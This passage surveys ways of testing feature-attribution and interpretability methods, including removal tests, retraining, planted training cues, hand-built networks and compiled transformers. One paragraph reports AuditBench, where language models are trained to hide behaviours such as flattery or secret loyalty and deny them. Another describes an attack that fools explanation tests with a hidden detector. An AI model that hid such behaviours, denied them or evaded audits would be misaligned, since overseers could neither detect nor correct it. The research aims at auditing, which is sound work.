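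A removal test can fail badly, as an artificial case described by Ju and colleagues shows. In this attack, by Slack and colleagues (2020), a detector sends ordinary inputs to one model and altered inputs to a second, which has no influence on real predictions. Deleting words alters the input, so a removal test on this system measures only the second model.

Ju and colleagues reply that the trick works only on people who treat the system as a black box, since anyone who inspects it will find the detector. That is a fair answer to a deliberate attack. It helps less with an ordinary network, which may also treat text with missing words differently from complete text but has no separate detector to find.

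Testers have a few partial remedies. One is to compare every method with random removal, as Sun and colleagues did, so that the baseline includes the damage done by deleting any words at all. This works only if deleting the method's chosen words disrupts the text no more than deleting random ones, and deleting a verb may damage a sentence more than deleting an article, regardless of how much the model relied on either word. Another is to replace words with likely alternatives, which keeps the text fluent, but the new words have their own effects. Sun also mentions tests that disturb a word's internal representation without deleting the word, and versions of AOPC rescaled so that models can be compared. She concludes that each intervention tests one kind of dependence and that researchers should read the scores alongside other evidence.

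### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps.

1. Explain the model's prediction for every image in the training and test data.
2. Remove the highest-scoring pixels from every image.
3. Train a new model on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy. The further it falls, the better the explanations.

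The new model was trained on images with holes, so the test images no longer differ from its training images in that respect. Surprisingly, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

However, ROAR tests a different model from the one the explanations describe. Suppose a classifier relies on "dull" and ignores "lifeless", and the two words always occur together. Highlighting "dull" is then correct. But when "dull" is removed from all the reviews, the new classifier learns to use "lifeless", its accuracy stays the same, and ROAR rates the correct highlight as worthless. The test measures whether an explanation identifies all the useful information in the data, but an explanation is supposed to describe only the information one model used.

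Cai and colleagues found a second fault, which is that removing the highest-scoring features first leaves those with strongly negative scores in place. A negative score can belong to a feature that two classes share but that counts more towards the other class. Such a feature still helps identify the right answer, so the new model can learn from it. They removed 90% of the pixels in three image datasets and reproduced Hooker and colleagues' finding that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR.

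They then reversed the test by keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest, so better explanations should give higher accuracy. They also tried retraining only the model's final layer on a tenth of the data, to stay closer to the original model and save time. Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets under these versions.

Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the new tests work, because they expected that order from theory. The argument is partly circular. The test blanks out pixels with the same reference input that Integrated Gradients uses, which gives that method an advantage that need not come from fidelity. Keeping pixels also creates a new information leak, since the retrained model could infer from the shape of the remaining pixels which class the explanation was for.

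Integrated Gradients, a favoured method, can still do badly on these tests. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between removing the least relevant pixels and removing the most relevant ones. With Integrated Gradients, the gap was 21.5 points for a convolutional network but 3.3 for a transformer, close to what random scores would give. They suggest that interactions between features may be one cause. For the function (x₁ - x₂)², with a reference input of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero at (1, 1), although changing either one alone would change the output.

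All these experiments used images. Retraining a large language model for every explanation method would take far more computation, and the objection about "dull" and "lifeless" would apply equally to text.

### Tests that share an operation with the method

Deleting one word and measuring the fall in probability is both a deletion test and the definition of occlusion. Ju and colleagues therefore argue that a removal test is itself an attribution method, so comparing an explanation with it measures how similar the two methods are, not how faithful either is.

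An experiment with BERT on SST-2 supported the argument. It tested three explanation methods, occlusion, HEDGE and Marg. Marg replaces a word with alternatives that are likely under BERT and averages the results. Only the operation used in the test varied. Higher values are better in every column.

| Method | Deleting the top words | Replacing the top words with BERT's suggestions | Padding the unimportant words |
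|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best when the test uses that method's own operation. Chen and colleagues had noticed a milder case of this in their own results. Occlusion beat HEDGE when they removed only a few words, and they suspected this was because occlusion's way of picking single words matched the measure.

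Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using such tests to compare methods, but the table also allows a less drastic reading. The words that HEDGE picks are enough to support the prediction by themselves, and removing the words that occlusion picks lowers it. Both are facts about the model, just as "good" in the toy model has a keep-only score of 2 and a removal score of -2. The criticism therefore doesn't rule out a claim such as "these words are enough for the prediction". It does apply to "this is the most faithful method", because that claim omits the operation, keeping or removing words, on which the ranking depends.

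The same group later used AOPC to test its phrase hierarchies and reported results for both deletion and padding. They argued that this was safe because they had taken their scoring rules from existing methods and had not tailored them to the test. Reporting both operations guards against a lucky choice between them. But their trees merge words whose occlusion scores affect each other, so a test that removes words still suits them better than it suits ACD, which leaves the input intact.

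### Stability under small changes

Another test that needs no ground truth changes the words or pixels slightly instead of removing them. If two inputs are nearly the same, their explanations should be too. Singh and colleagues applied this test to ACD using adversarial changes, which are small alterations chosen to change a model's prediction.

Singh and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits in five ways, with 100 random predictions for each attack. For each image, they ranked the pixels by the order in which ACD added them to the tree, then correlated the rankings before and after the attack. Because ACD's trees are specific to a class, the researchers averaged the correlations for the original class and the new one. The averages were between 0.59 and 0.76, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 when they built the trees from occlusion scores instead. They concluded that ACD's hierarchy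 captures fundamental features of an image and largely ignores the noise that adversarial changes exploit.

But the noise changed the network's prediction, so something in its computation must have changed, and a faithful explanation ought to show it. The low figures for occlusion may even count against ACD. Occlusion scores measure the effects of removing pixels, so an unstable occlusion tree suggests that the network responded differently to removals after the attack. Even a method that ranked pixels by brightness, without using the network, would probably look very stable.

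Critics of other methods have used the same test in reverse. In one study that Ju and colleagues discuss, changing fewer than 10% of a text's words on average lowered the rank correlation between explanations by over 20%, although the predicted class stayed the same. The study presents this as evidence that LIME and Integrated Gradients are fragile. Ju and colleagues object that the class staying the same is weak evidence that the model's reasoning did too, because with two classes, even a model that reasoned at random would keep its answer half the time.

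The researchers built a model to show that the reasoning itself can change. One part of the model selects 20% of the words, and a second part classifies the text from those words alone, so the selected words are known to be all that the classifier used. The researchers then searched for synonyms that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. With up to 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of SST-2 sentences had a version in which the model selected none of the same words, counting synonyms as the same. With 20% replaced, 50.5% did. The researchers were looking for the worst cases, and a model that has to pick a few words may switch between them more easily than an ordinary classifier would. But the results prove that two texts with the same meaning and the same prediction can have different correct explanations.

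*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) still counts stability among its requirements for a trustworthy method, meaning that similar inputs to the same model must give similar explanations, within reasonable perturbations. Sanchez and Yu, the latter also a co-author of ACD, argue that an explanation that shifts with random noise will lead its users to conflicting conclusions. That is a good reason to distrust a method whose scores vary when the model's behaviour does not. Adversarial changes are a poor way to find such cases, because they are meant to alter the model's behaviour.

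Ju and colleagues suggest running stability tests on models trained to resist adversarial changes, and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both steps make it more likely that the model treats the two inputs alike. A tester could also check this directly by removing the same parts from both inputs and comparing the changes in output. If those changes match but the explanations don't, the explanation method is at fault.

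## Rules planted in the training data

Experimenters can also get ground truth by controlling what the model learns. They add a rule to the training data, for example that every text containing a certain invented word is labelled positive. After confirming that the trained network follows the rule, they check whether explanations highlight the invented word. Sarpong and Commey point out that this gives a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which human annotations can't supply.

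### Three rules and two checks

Bastings and colleagues worked out this test for text classifiers. They planted three kinds of rule, using invented words that never occur in the original data:

- **Single token:** "#0" anywhere in the text means class 0, and "#1" means class 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" mean the same as before, but only if a third invented word, the context token, is also present.
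- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the class.

The last two imitate cues that real models use. In a film review, "3 out of 10" is a sign of a negative verdict, but "3" alone is not.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Take random texts from a real dataset, insert the invented words at random positions and set the label by the rule, whatever the original label was. Add enough of these texts to make the dataset 20% larger.
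2. For the two-token rules, also put one of the invented words alone into some ordinary texts and leave their labels unchanged, so that one word is not a reliable cue.
3. Train one network on this mixture and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both networks on new texts that all contain the rule.
5. Explain the first network's predictions and see how highly each method ranks the invented words.

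Step 4 provides two checks. The network trained on the mixture should score close to 100%, which shows that it learned the rule. The other network should score 50%, which shows that the rest of the text doesn't give the label away. Bastings and colleagues ran the test on an LSTM and on BERT, with three datasets and three rules. The lowest accuracy in the first check was 99.7%, and every network in the second scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three rules.

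They scored the explanations by precision at k and mean rank. Precision at k is the share of the rule's k tokens that appear among the k highest-ranked tokens, with k = 1 for the single-token rule and k = 2 for the others. Mean rank is the average position of the rule's lowest-ranked token. If an explanation ranks "#1" first and the context token fifteenth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 15.

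### Which methods found the planted tokens

The datasets were SST-2, with about 20 tokens per text; IMDB, with texts about ten times as long; and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. A random ranking scored 0.10 at best.

| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
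| LSTM | Length of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients, zero reference input | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM | LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| BERT | Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
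| BERT | Integrated Gradients, mask token as reference input | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

Gradient length, the method that ranked "eastwood" first in the earlier example, was easily the best for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM. Gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM, but only 35% of the tokens in the token-in-context rule on IMDB. A developer who tested only the simplest rule would have missed this drop.

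Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. These examples all come from BERT and the single-token rule:

- A gradient is a list of numbers for each token, and something has to reduce it to one score. On SST-2, taking its length gave a precision of 0.99, and taking its mean gave 0.41.
- On IMDB, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 with the mask token as reference input, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding.
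- On the toxicity data, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered Integrated Gradients from 0.69 to 0.27.
- On the same data, giving LIME 1,000 altered texts instead of 100 raised its precision from 0.67 to 0.98.

A result for "Integrated Gradients" therefore means little without its settings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found a planted token in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to averaging the gradient. Averaging can be only part of the reason, since averaged gradients still reached 0.41 in the newer test.

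### What high accuracy proves

Accuracy near 100% shows that a network uses the planted rule, but the network may use other words too. About five sixths of the training texts are ordinary ones that it has to classify from their prose, and nothing in training forces it to ignore the prose when an invented word appears. If "#1" adds 10 to the logit and "dull" subtracts 2, the network still follows the rule every time, but "dull" affects its output, so an explanation that gives "dull" a score of -2 is correct. Precision at k mostly avoids this problem because it is computed only from the top-ranked tokens, and a token that can outweigh the rest of any review must have a large effect.

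The checks have a more serious gap for the two-token rules. Every text in the rule-only test set contains the complete rule, so a network that followed "#0" and "#1" and ignored the context token would pass both checks. The lone tokens in the training data discourage this shortcut, but neither check measures whether they prevented it. If a network learned the shortcut, a correct explanation would highlight one token and might score only 0.5. On IMDB, no method scored above 0.73 for the LSTM with the token-in-context rule. The methods may have failed, or the network may not always have needed the context token. Testing the network on texts with only one of the two tokens would help show which happened.

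Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made it much harder for a network to succeed without using the planted cue. Before adding the cue, they kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. With two classes, a network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 - r). In their main experiments r was 0.5, so the original content did not predict the label. The chance that a network that ignores the cue would get 95% of 200 test images right is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

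Zhou and colleagues took this step because of a flaw in an earlier experiment, in which dogs and birds each had their own kind of background. The experimenters had assumed that a correct highlight would cover only the background, because the network did well on backgrounds alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone.

A network can also use the absence of a cue. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, the network can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. A highlight on that empty edge would be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore accepted highlights wherever any version of the cue could appear.

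They trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, each with one of five cues: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for those nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered area. When that area covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, put an average of 69% of the attribution there. The methods often located a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the cue.

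*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a language model. It scored features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal values into parts that are easier to interpret. On pairs of texts that differed by a known edit, attribution identified inserted sentiment fairly well (0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but deleted sentiment only at about chance level (0.52).

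For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. This is strong evidence against reading attention weights as scores for individual words, but it doesn't show that the weights misrepresented the network's internals. An LSTM had already mixed information from neighbouring words into each position, so attention to "beer" may have picked up the article in front of it.

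In a second version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were random. When the matching articles were in the first half, the first network trained gave them all its attention. Over eleven training runs, however, their share of the attention averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. With this much variation, a single run could have supported almost any conclusion. This is a reason for caution about the table above, where every figure comes from a single trained network.

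They also tested models that select some of the words in a text and classify it from those alone, which DeYoung and colleagues treat as faithful by construction. Some of these models selected random articles along with the informative ones, so the construction doesn't guarantee that every selected word affected the prediction.

### When the user does not know the cue

In all these experiments the tester knows which feature to look for, but a developer hunting for false cues usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the developer's situation with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. Their cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each tied to one class.

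They verified reliance by intervention. They took images without the cue that the network had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue and counted how many moved into that class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. Three comparisons followed, all using an index of image similarity on which 1 means identical:

- **Known cue:** does the spurious network's highlight, on an image with the cue, match a map that marks only the cue?
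- **Cause for concern:** on images without the cue, do the spurious and normal networks have similar highlights? If they do, a user has nothing to notice.
- **False alarm:** on images with the cue, does the normal network's highlight look like the spurious network's, or like the map of the cue?

The methods marked the visible tag when it was in the picture. On hand X-rays, three of the four scored 0.65 to 0.67 for how well they matched the map, and Guided BackProp scored 0.81. But the methods also tended to mark the tag for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the spurious network and 0.76 for the normal one, so a highlighted tag did not show whether the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

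The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For plain gradients on hand X-rays, the score was 0.37, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. The highlights therefore differed, but those of two normal networks might differ too, and a user with only one network has nothing to compare its highlights with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some knew about the possible cues and some did not. The medians for the spurious network were:

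| What people saw | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad highlights | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Highlights made people somewhat more hesitant, but not enough to reject the network. Only TCAV led them to reject it, and only when they knew about the cues. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies, so users can only test for cues they already suspect.

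Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the similarity scores were nearly uninterpretable. In one toy task, an ideal heat map scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure and pure noise scored 0.965. They trained 100 networks with a cue and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether its network had been trained with the cue. On new networks, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time with heat maps, depending on the cue, compared with 50% for guessing.

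Heat maps can therefore contain information about a false cue that people fail to see. But the classifier had an advantage over any real user. Although the cue was called unknown, the classifier was trained on 140 networks whose status the researchers already knew, 70 with the cue it would be tested on and 70 without.

### A cue in 0.3% of the reviews

The invented words that Bastings and colleagues planted are perfect cues and appear in a sixth of the training texts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted much weaker cues by inserting one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones, about 0.3% of the training set. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews.

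The names had a large effect, but the rest of the text still mattered. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original name to 54% with the name from the negative reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the name from the positive reviews. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. At a frequency of 0.1%, even a name that matched its class only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

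This model uses both the name and the prose, so an explanation need not always rank the name first. Eshuijs and colleagues instead inserted either the planted name or a random one into 1,000 positive reviews and checked whether the planted name tended to get a higher score. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did.

They also traced the cue inside the model. They ran it on a review with the planted name, replaced one component's values with those from a run with a random name, and measured the change in the output. The effect depended mainly on the first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and on a few late attention heads, which move information between tokens. Copying the values along this path into runs with a random name reproduced 11.0 points of a 19.5-point fall in accuracy, or just over half of the effect.

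This led to a new attribution method, which multiplies each selected head's attention to a token by how far that token's information pushes the output towards a class. The method ranked planted names above random ones as well as LIME did, with a wider gap between their scores, and it needed one run of the model where LIME needed 3,000. Switching off the selected heads cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. These results support the traced path, but the new method had an advantage over LIME because the researchers designed it after studying how this model processes these names.

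### From planted rules to natural behaviour

A method's success can depend on the kind of evidence it has to find. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, tested language models with seven billion parameters on sentences where grammar or facts supply the ground truth. In "The girl who babysits the children doesn't", for example, the verb has to agree with "girl". For Mistral, a reader who checked the preceding tokens in order of gradient size had to go through 32% of them to find the first such clue, compared with 53% in random order. When the task was to name a book's main character and the clue was the title, gradient order did worse than random order, requiring 26% of the tokens compared with 15%. The two tests also differed in what they explained (the choice between a singular and a plural verb in one, the name itself in the other), so the kind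 of evidence may not be the only cause.

How experimenters plant a behaviour can also affect how useful a tool appears. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it. Some models learned from example conversations and others from documents that described the behaviour. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. Among models trained on documents and given the milder of two kinds of training in denial, tools that read or alter a model's internal values raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, the same tools made almost no difference. A study that used only documents would therefore have overstated the tools' benefit.

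*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviour that nobody had planted. Its system searches a model's answers for oddities and edits the prompt to find the cause. Gemma, a model from Google, misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were called a and b. The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour, with and without three tools that read the model's internal values. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped to uncover planted behaviours in earlier studies.

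This is good reason to doubt that results carry over, though the task had changed too. Agents in earlier studies had to discover a hidden behaviour, whereas the agent in this one was told the behaviour and the edit, and could already infer a good deal from the conversation. Neither study tested word scores, so it is still unknown whether results carry over for LIME or Integrated Gradients.

### Two tokens and how they combine

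Even a perfect score on the two-token rules would not measure whether an explanation captures the interaction between the tokens, which matters most for phrase hierarchies. For example, two hypothetical models could both output 4 when "#1" and the context token are present, and 0 when neither is. The first outputs 0 for either token alone, as the planted rule requires. The second adds the tokens' contributions, so it outputs 2 for either token alone. Each token's Shapley value is 2 in both models, so the highlights are identical and the precision is 1.0 both times, but the interaction is 4 in the first model and 0 in the second.

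Under the ordered-pair rule, a highlight on "#0" and "#1" also doesn't show that swapping them would reverse the prediction. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that word scores don't show a model's logic or its interactions, and they left methods designed for interactions to later work. Most phrase hierarchies would also work poorly on their texts, because the two tokens can be up to 50 tokens apart, too far for a tree that joins only neighbouring words.

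Planting the two tokens side by side would remove that obstacle, but the correct phrase scores would still be unknown. The training labels set the correct class when both tokens are present, but not how large the network's output should be for the pair or for either token alone. Two networks with perfect accuracy can therefore differ in the size of all these outputs.

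## Models whose computation is known

Training data can make a network give the right labels without determining how it computes them. Researchers can be sure of the computation if they write the network themselves. Nobody can write a language model by hand, so some researchers compromise by relying partly on training, which makes the ground truth less certain.

### Weights set by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four small LSTMs by choosing every weight. They solve three tasks:

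- **Counting:** does a string contain more a's than b's? The network has one counter, which goes up for each "a" and down for each "b".
- **Subsequences:** does the string contain an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it, or likewise "b" then "c", "c" then "d", or "d" then "c"? Hao wrote two networks for this task. One uses counters. The other simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads.
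- **Brackets:** which closing bracket has to come next? The network stores a stack of the brackets that are still open.

All four networks solve their tasks perfectly. Hao used them to test occlusion, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output's value back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer.

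The only results in the study that fully matched Hao's expectations were those of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the counting task. On the bracket network, all three gradient methods gave zero everywhere. Some of that network's internal values are so large that its activation functions have levelled off, so a tiny change to the input doesn't change the output.

The two subsequence networks classify every string identically, but their heat maps looked very different. For the automaton network, plain gradients, gradient times input and LRP highlighted only the last symbol. Occlusion also failed, because it replaces a symbol with zeros, which reset this network to its starting state. In "acb", replacing the "c" erases the effect of the "a", so the output depends on "b" alone. The prediction flips, and occlusion gives credit to the irrelevant "c".

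Hao also ran a deletion test, repeatedly removing the highest-scoring symbol until no subsequence was left. Any string of these four letters is a valid input, so deletion doesn't produce the broken text that complicates such tests on English. The table gives the average percentage of the string that had to be removed, with lower percentages being better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
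|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Plain gradients | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible order | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated Gradients scored close to the best possible on one network and close to a random ordering on the other. A developer doesn't know which of these two networks their own trained network resembles.

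Some of the failures depend on what Hao expected. In "aacb", either "a" is enough to form a subsequence with "b", so removing one of them does not change the output, and occlusion gives both a score of zero. Hao counts this as a miss, although the scores correctly measure the effect of removing one symbol.

### Predictors written as formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that are sums of separate terms. A simple example would be

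F(x) = x₁ + x₂x₃

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 2 and 3, the x₂x₃ term contributes exactly 6 to the output and the other term contributes exactly 1. An explainer that scores features one at a time gives no score for x₂x₃, so the researchers added its scores for x₂ and x₃ and compared the total with 6. They generated 2,000 formulas and tested five explainers, including LIME and SHAP. Errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction.

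SHAP did best. The researchers also trained predictors with the same additive structure on real data and measured the cosine distance between the explanation's contributions and the true ones, which is 0 when the proportions are right. On the three tabular datasets, SHAP's distance was never above 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

However, SHAP had an advantage. Within each group of interacting features, exact Shapley values add up to the group's contribution minus its average, and the researchers add that average back before they compare. An exact calculation would therefore get a perfect score by definition, and SHAP's small errors mostly reflect how closely it approximates those values. Comparing totals also doesn't test how an explainer divides an interaction among its features. In the toy model for "not very good", all three words interact, so any three scores that add up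 to -3 would pass.

Contextual decomposition, which ACD builds on, has been tested in a similar way. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained 50 LSTMs to add two numbers hidden among irrelevant ones. The correct score for each of the two is the number itself, and every other score should be zero. Contextual decomposition, occlusion, gradient times input and one version of LRP produced scores that correlated almost perfectly with the numbers. Fewer methods passed when the task was subtraction.

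Addition involves no interaction between inputs, so passing an addition test is little evidence that a method's phrase scores are accurate. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) points out that even a model that ignores the order of its inputs can add. It also warns that a method that passes the subtraction test may still be unsuitable for a complex task.

### Programs compiled into transformers

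*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that writes weights automatically. It turns a program into a working network. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations on single tokens become feed-forward layers, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads.

One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer marks each token as "x" or not, and an attention head then averages the marks. Each variable in the program has its own space in the network, so a researcher can check claims about where the network stores a variable or which component computes it. Hao's networks support checks on input scores, but they are LSTMs, and most current language models are transformers.

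Compiled networks have mostly zero weights and look very different from trained ones. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing them with ordinary training. The "x" counter shrank from 14 internal dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. The compressed network for a program that sorts numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same values as the original's (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8). It seemed to store each token's destination as one number, whereas the original had a separate dimension for each possible destination. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, which could not have been detected by measuring accuracy alone.

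Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, addressed the problem by training new networks to follow the program internally. The training adds two requirements to getting the right answer:

1. Take a variable in the program and give it the value it would have for a different input. Do the same to the matching component of the network. The two outputs should still agree.
2. Do the same to a component that matches nothing in the program. The network's output should not change.

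An earlier version of the technique imposed only the first requirement, and it produced networks in which components meant to be idle affected the output. The benchmark now has 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. The ground truth is slightly less certain than in a compiled network, because setting idle components to zero, which was never done in training, sometimes changed the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely accurate, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

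Others have since built on these networks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels the roles of 163 components in 84 circuits to test whether an AI agent can work out what each component does.

### Networks trained on a known grammar

None of these tests checks whether an explanation finds the right groups of symbols, which is what a phrase hierarchy is supposed to do. The closest existing test is in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* by Jumelet and Zuidema (2023). They trained small networks to tell well-formed strings from corrupted ones until accuracy was 100% on both training and test data. They reasoned that a network can reach perfect accuracy only if it has learned the grammar, so symbols that depend on each other in the grammar should interact strongly in the network.

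They call these "grey box" models because they know the rule the network must follow but not how its weights implement it. The same is true of networks trained on planted rules, except that in a grey box model the rule determines the whole task.

An explanation gives a strength to every pair of symbols. Suppose, for the string "([])", a method returns these invented strengths:

| | ( | [ | ] | ) |
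|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **[** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| **]** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **)** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Jumelet and Zuidema score such a matrix by its Average Relative Rank. In each row, they rank the entries from 0 for the weakest to N - 1 for the strongest, where N is the number of symbols, and divide the rank of the true partner by N - 1. In the first row, the partner of "(" is ")", which has the highest strength, so the row scores 3/3 = 1. In the second row, the partner of "[" is "]", which ranks just below ")", so the row scores 2/3. The last two rows score 1, and the average is 0.92. A random matrix scores about 0.5.

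The metric uses only the order of the strengths, so a method can score 1 even if every strength is wrong by a factor of ten.

The methods they tested include:

- **Group ablation**, which is the removal score of a pair.
- **Archipelago**, described above.
- **The Shapley Interaction Index (SII)**, which measures the interaction between two symbols and averages it over the possible sets of other symbols present. **The Shapley-Taylor Interaction Index (STII)** is a variant.
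- **The Hessian**, which uses second derivatives to measure how the effect of one symbol changes with another.
- **Integrated Hessians**, which applies the procedure of Integrated Gradients twice to get a score for a pair.

Most of these need a reference input, and Jumelet and Zuidema varied it separately from the method.

### Which pairs the methods found

In the first language, a string is well formed if its first two symbols are the same. The rest of the string is random, so the only true pair is the first and second symbols. The Hessian, which needs no reference input, scored 0.93, or 0.66 when multiplied by the input. The other methods' scores depended on the reference input:

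| Method | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| STII | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| SII | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Group ablation | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Archipelago's score rose from 0.24 to 1.00 when the reference input changed from well-formed strings to corrupted ones. Its keep-only score measures what a pair adds to the reference input. A matching pair can make a corrupted string well formed but can't improve one that is already well formed, which may explain the difference.

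The second language consists of strings of correctly nested round and square brackets, up to 20 symbols long. The networks learned from 15,000 strings. The table shows five of the reference inputs, including one that switches each bracket's type, so "(" becomes "[" and ")" becomes "]". The last column uses strings that agree with whichever symbols remain.

| Method | Zeros | Swapped brackets | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings | Strings that fit the remaining symbols |
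|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| SII | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| STII | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.67 | – |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.55 | – |

The swap works so well because it fits the grammar. Let the output be 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise. Swapping one bracket of the pair "()" gives "[)" or "(]", which are both ill-formed, but swapping both gives "[]", which is well-formed. The interaction is therefore 1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2. Two brackets from different pairs have no such relationship. This reference input was chosen with prior knowledge of the rule that the method was supposed to find. Jumelet and Zuidema say it is unclear what the equivalent would be for natural language.

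Group ablation's perfect score is harder to interpret. Swapping a whole pair leaves the string well formed, so the output barely changes, while swapping brackets from two different pairs breaks the string. Under the paper's formula, the true pair should therefore have the smallest effect in its row. A score of 1.00 seems possible only if the smallest effect is ranked first.

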